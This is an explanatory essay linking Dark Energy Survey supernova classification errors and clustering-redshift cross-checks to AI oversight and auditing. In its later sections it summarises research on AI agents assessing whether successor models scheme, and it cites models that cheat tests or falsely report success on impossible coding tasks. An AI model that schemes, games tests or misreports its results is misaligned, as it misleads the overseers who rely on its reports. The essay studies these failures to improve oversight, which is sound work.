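Vincenzi and colleagues measured how much classification errors would affect the survey's main result, w, which is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, which never changes, w is exactly −1.

The confirmed supernovae were too few and too bright to train SuperNNova, so the team trained it on up to 287,000 simulated ones. Real supernovae may be more varied than the simulated ones, and the team was wary of testing a classifier on the same simulation used to train it, so they built simulations from three libraries of contaminants. Library A was the main one, library B came from an earlier survey's analysis, and library C used the Dark Energy Survey's own supernovae. They also made a version of A in which most contaminants were 0.5 magnitudes brighter. The table shows what percentage of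 the objects classified as type Ia were something else.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on A, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Library B | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Library C | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Each network did best on its own library. Someone who had tested the second network only on library B would have expected 1.0% contamination, but the actual rate could be nearly three times as high.

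This hardly affected w. With the network trained on library A and BEAMS handling the probabilities, contamination shifted w by between 0.002 and 0.008, depending on the simulation, compared with an expected statistical uncertainty of 0.039. Treating every supernova with a suitable light curve as type Ia shifted w by up to 0.08, so classification was worth doing, but it did not have to be perfect.

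Those shifts come from simulations, in which the team knew every supernova's type. On real data, they could only compare versions of the analysis. Changing the training library moved w by 0.006 or 0.010, against a statistical uncertainty of 0.034. The analysis also fitted a factor that corrects each network's odds that a supernova is a contaminant. The factor was 0.26 for the network trained on A and 4.11 for the one trained on B, so the first seemed to overstate those odds about fourfold and the second to understate them by about as much. With so few contaminants, the data constrain these factors poorly. The networks' probabilities for individual supernovae may therefore be quite wrong even though w is little affected.

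### What the later analyses found

The final sample contained 1,635 supernovae from the survey, and *The Dark Energy Survey* (2024) puts 1,499 of them above a probability of 0.5. A companion paper on the sources of error, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2024), compared three classifiers as well as three training libraries. Using supernovae alone, it attributes an uncertainty of 0.028 in w to contamination, 0.057 to the calibration of brightness and 0.133 to the astrophysics of type Ia supernovae. (The 0.028 is not comparable with the 2021 shifts, which assumed outside knowledge of how much matter the universe contains.)

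The mistakes found later did not involve classification. Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, recalibrated the data and repeated the analysis. Someone doing unrelated work had noticed that the original software used an approximate formula for the effect of dust on colour. The team also found that an input file gave nine calibration tests a weight of 0.3 each instead of 1/3. The squares of the weights should add up to 1, but 9 × 0.3² is 0.81, so the published calibration uncertainty was about 20% too small. Combined with other supernova and cosmological data, the original analysis had favoured changing over constant dark energy at 4.2 standard deviations. After all the changes, this fell to 3.2.

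No test of the classifier could have exposed these errors. The team could find and correct them because the survey had published most of its software and input files.

### Redshifts from neighbouring galaxies

Another way to find errors is to measure the same quantity by a method with different weaknesses. Galaxies cluster, so two that appear close together on the sky are more likely than chance to be at the same distance. Jeffrey Newman (2008), in *Calibrating Redshift Distributions Beyond Spectroscopic Limits with Cross-Correlations*, showed how astronomers can use this to find the redshift distribution of galaxies too faint for spectra. The galaxies with known redshifts need not resemble the faint ones, as long as they cover the same part of the sky.

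The method divides the galaxies with known redshifts, the reference sample, into narrow slices of redshift. For each slice, astronomers measure how many more unlabelled galaxies lie near the reference galaxies than chance would put there. Call this excess C, and let R be the corresponding excess of reference galaxies around each other. Let m be how strongly matter clusters at that redshift, Δz the width of the slice, and p the density of unlabelled galaxies per unit of redshift. Galaxies follow the clumps of matter more or less closely depending on their kind, so let b be the strength of this effect for the unlabelled galaxies and r its strength for the reference galaxies. Then

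C = p × b × r × Δz × m

R = r² × m

and eliminating r gives

p × b = C / (Δz × √(R × m))

Suppose this comes to 10 at redshift 0.5 and 5 at redshift 1.0, in arbitrary units. If b is the same at both redshifts, the unlabelled galaxies are twice as common at 0.5 as at 1.0. If b is 1.5 times as large at redshift 1.0, they are three times as common at 0.5. The measurement alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, as *Calibrating photometric redshift distributions with cross-correlations* (2009) and *Euclid* (2025) point out. The 2009 paper concludes that astronomers may still need spectra for a fair sample of the faint galaxies.

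Ruggeri, Blake and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering redshift distribution calibration of weak lensing surveys*, applied the method to three surveys, using reference galaxies between redshifts 0.1 and 1.6. They used simulations to estimate how b changes and doubled the uncertainty to be safe. They also corrected for gravitational lensing, by which nearby matter changes the apparent brightness and density of distant galaxies and so creates false associations. In every slice of all three surveys, the results agreed with earlier colour-based results within the uncertainties.

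This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two colour-based methods, which could both fail where galaxies of one colour lie at several redshifts. But the method gives the redshift distribution of a whole sample, not the redshift of any one galaxy, and it cannot be used at redshifts where there are no reference galaxies.

### From averages to single answers

One contaminant among 1,635 supernovae that is one magnitude too faint shifts their average brightness by 1/1,635, or 0.0006 magnitudes. Ordinary scatter of 0.15 magnitudes already makes the average uncertain by 0.15/√1,635, or 0.0037 magnitudes, so there is no need to find the contaminant.

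Some uses of AI have the same tolerance. Suppose an automated checker approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and approves 62% of a model's answers overall. If p is the share of answers that are right, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.62, so p is 0.60. A developer can calculate this without knowing which answers the checker misjudged. However, the 90% and 20% rates must hold on hard cases, and measuring them there requires trusted labels.

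Oversight often depends on individual answers, such as whether a particular model is safe to release. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, someone who relies on 100 independent answers has a 63% chance that at least one is wrong.

Comparing matched groups would be the easiest of astronomy's checks to copy. A developer could group questions by propensity score and see whether the checker approves similar shares of the verified and unverified answers in each group. A large difference would be a warning, but the comparison could miss a checker that accepts plausible mistakes equally often among verified and unverified answers.

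Astronomy's use of several classifiers also applies in part to AI oversight. If two checkers disagree on 6% of answers, at least one is wrong on each of those answers, so their error rates add up to at least 6%. Their agreement on the other answers doesn't set an upper limit on their error rates, because both can make the same mistake.

An equivalent of clustering redshifts is harder to find. It would have to be evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the answer. A forecast can be checked against such evidence when the event happens, and a design when someone builds it. For a claim that an AI system is safe, the event may be the accident that the claim was meant to rule out.

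### Errors that many studies share

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

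One reason is that individual studies may contain errors that reviewers miss. Another is that every study may be correct, within its stated uncertainty, while the assessment combines them wrongly. The paper imagines ten studies that all suggest a model is safe but rest on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each study has a 50% chance of giving a reassuring result about a model that is in fact scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten reassure is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten studies would then reassure whatever the truth. The chance becomes

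0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 10%

which is about 100 times as high. Another hundred studies based on the same theory could not bring it below 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, reviewers who share biases, and studies that share methods. Some are easy to see, such as the correlation between two papers that use the same technique. Others can involve a group of papers even though no two are correlated. A reviewer could avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses the papers, the reviewer has to trust its choice.

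Science usually corrects shared errors eventually. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then relativity ended the belief. The Dark Energy Survey's mistakes did no harm in the year or two before the reanalysis, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system before anyone found the mistake.

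It is less certain that errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research, which also has shared assumptions and biased reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect it, including the volume of work and mistakes that people rarely make. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the tested model that the test is for scheming. They do not measure the difference, but they cite evidence that models misbehave on tasks they cannot do. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are useful for this check because any claim of success must be false.

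The paper also proposes experiments on problems whose answers researchers already know. In one, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with the help of other agents. In another, agents predict correlated events, which would test whether they can combine evidence properly.

### What a random audit can establish

The most direct check is to draw target cases at random, obtain trusted labels for them and count the errors. Because the sample is random, the result depends on neither overlap nor covariate shift. Suppose an audit of 200 hard cases finds 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of

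√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 2.1 percentage points

and therefore a 95% margin of about four points.

If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 cases would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1% rate would mean about 1,000 errors in 100,000 answers. When n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

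Correlated errors make an audit less precise. Suppose the 200 cases are ten conclusions from each of 20 research projects, and the errors within a project have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, so the 200 cases give only as much precision as about 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from four points to about ten.

The calculation also assumes a trusted label for every case drawn. If experts cannot settle 15 of the 300 and the other 285 answers are right, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 5%.

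Reviewers may also miss errors in the cases they do judge. If they notice only 60% of the errors, an observed error rate of 10% means a true rate of about 17%, and the upper limit on the error rate from 300 apparently clean cases rises from 1% to 1.7%. The red-team experiment suggests a way to estimate the reviewers' detection rate, which is to plant errors and count how many they find. If they find 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%. For a model trained on human approval, this estimate is probably too high, because the model's own errors are likely to be harder to find than the planted ones.
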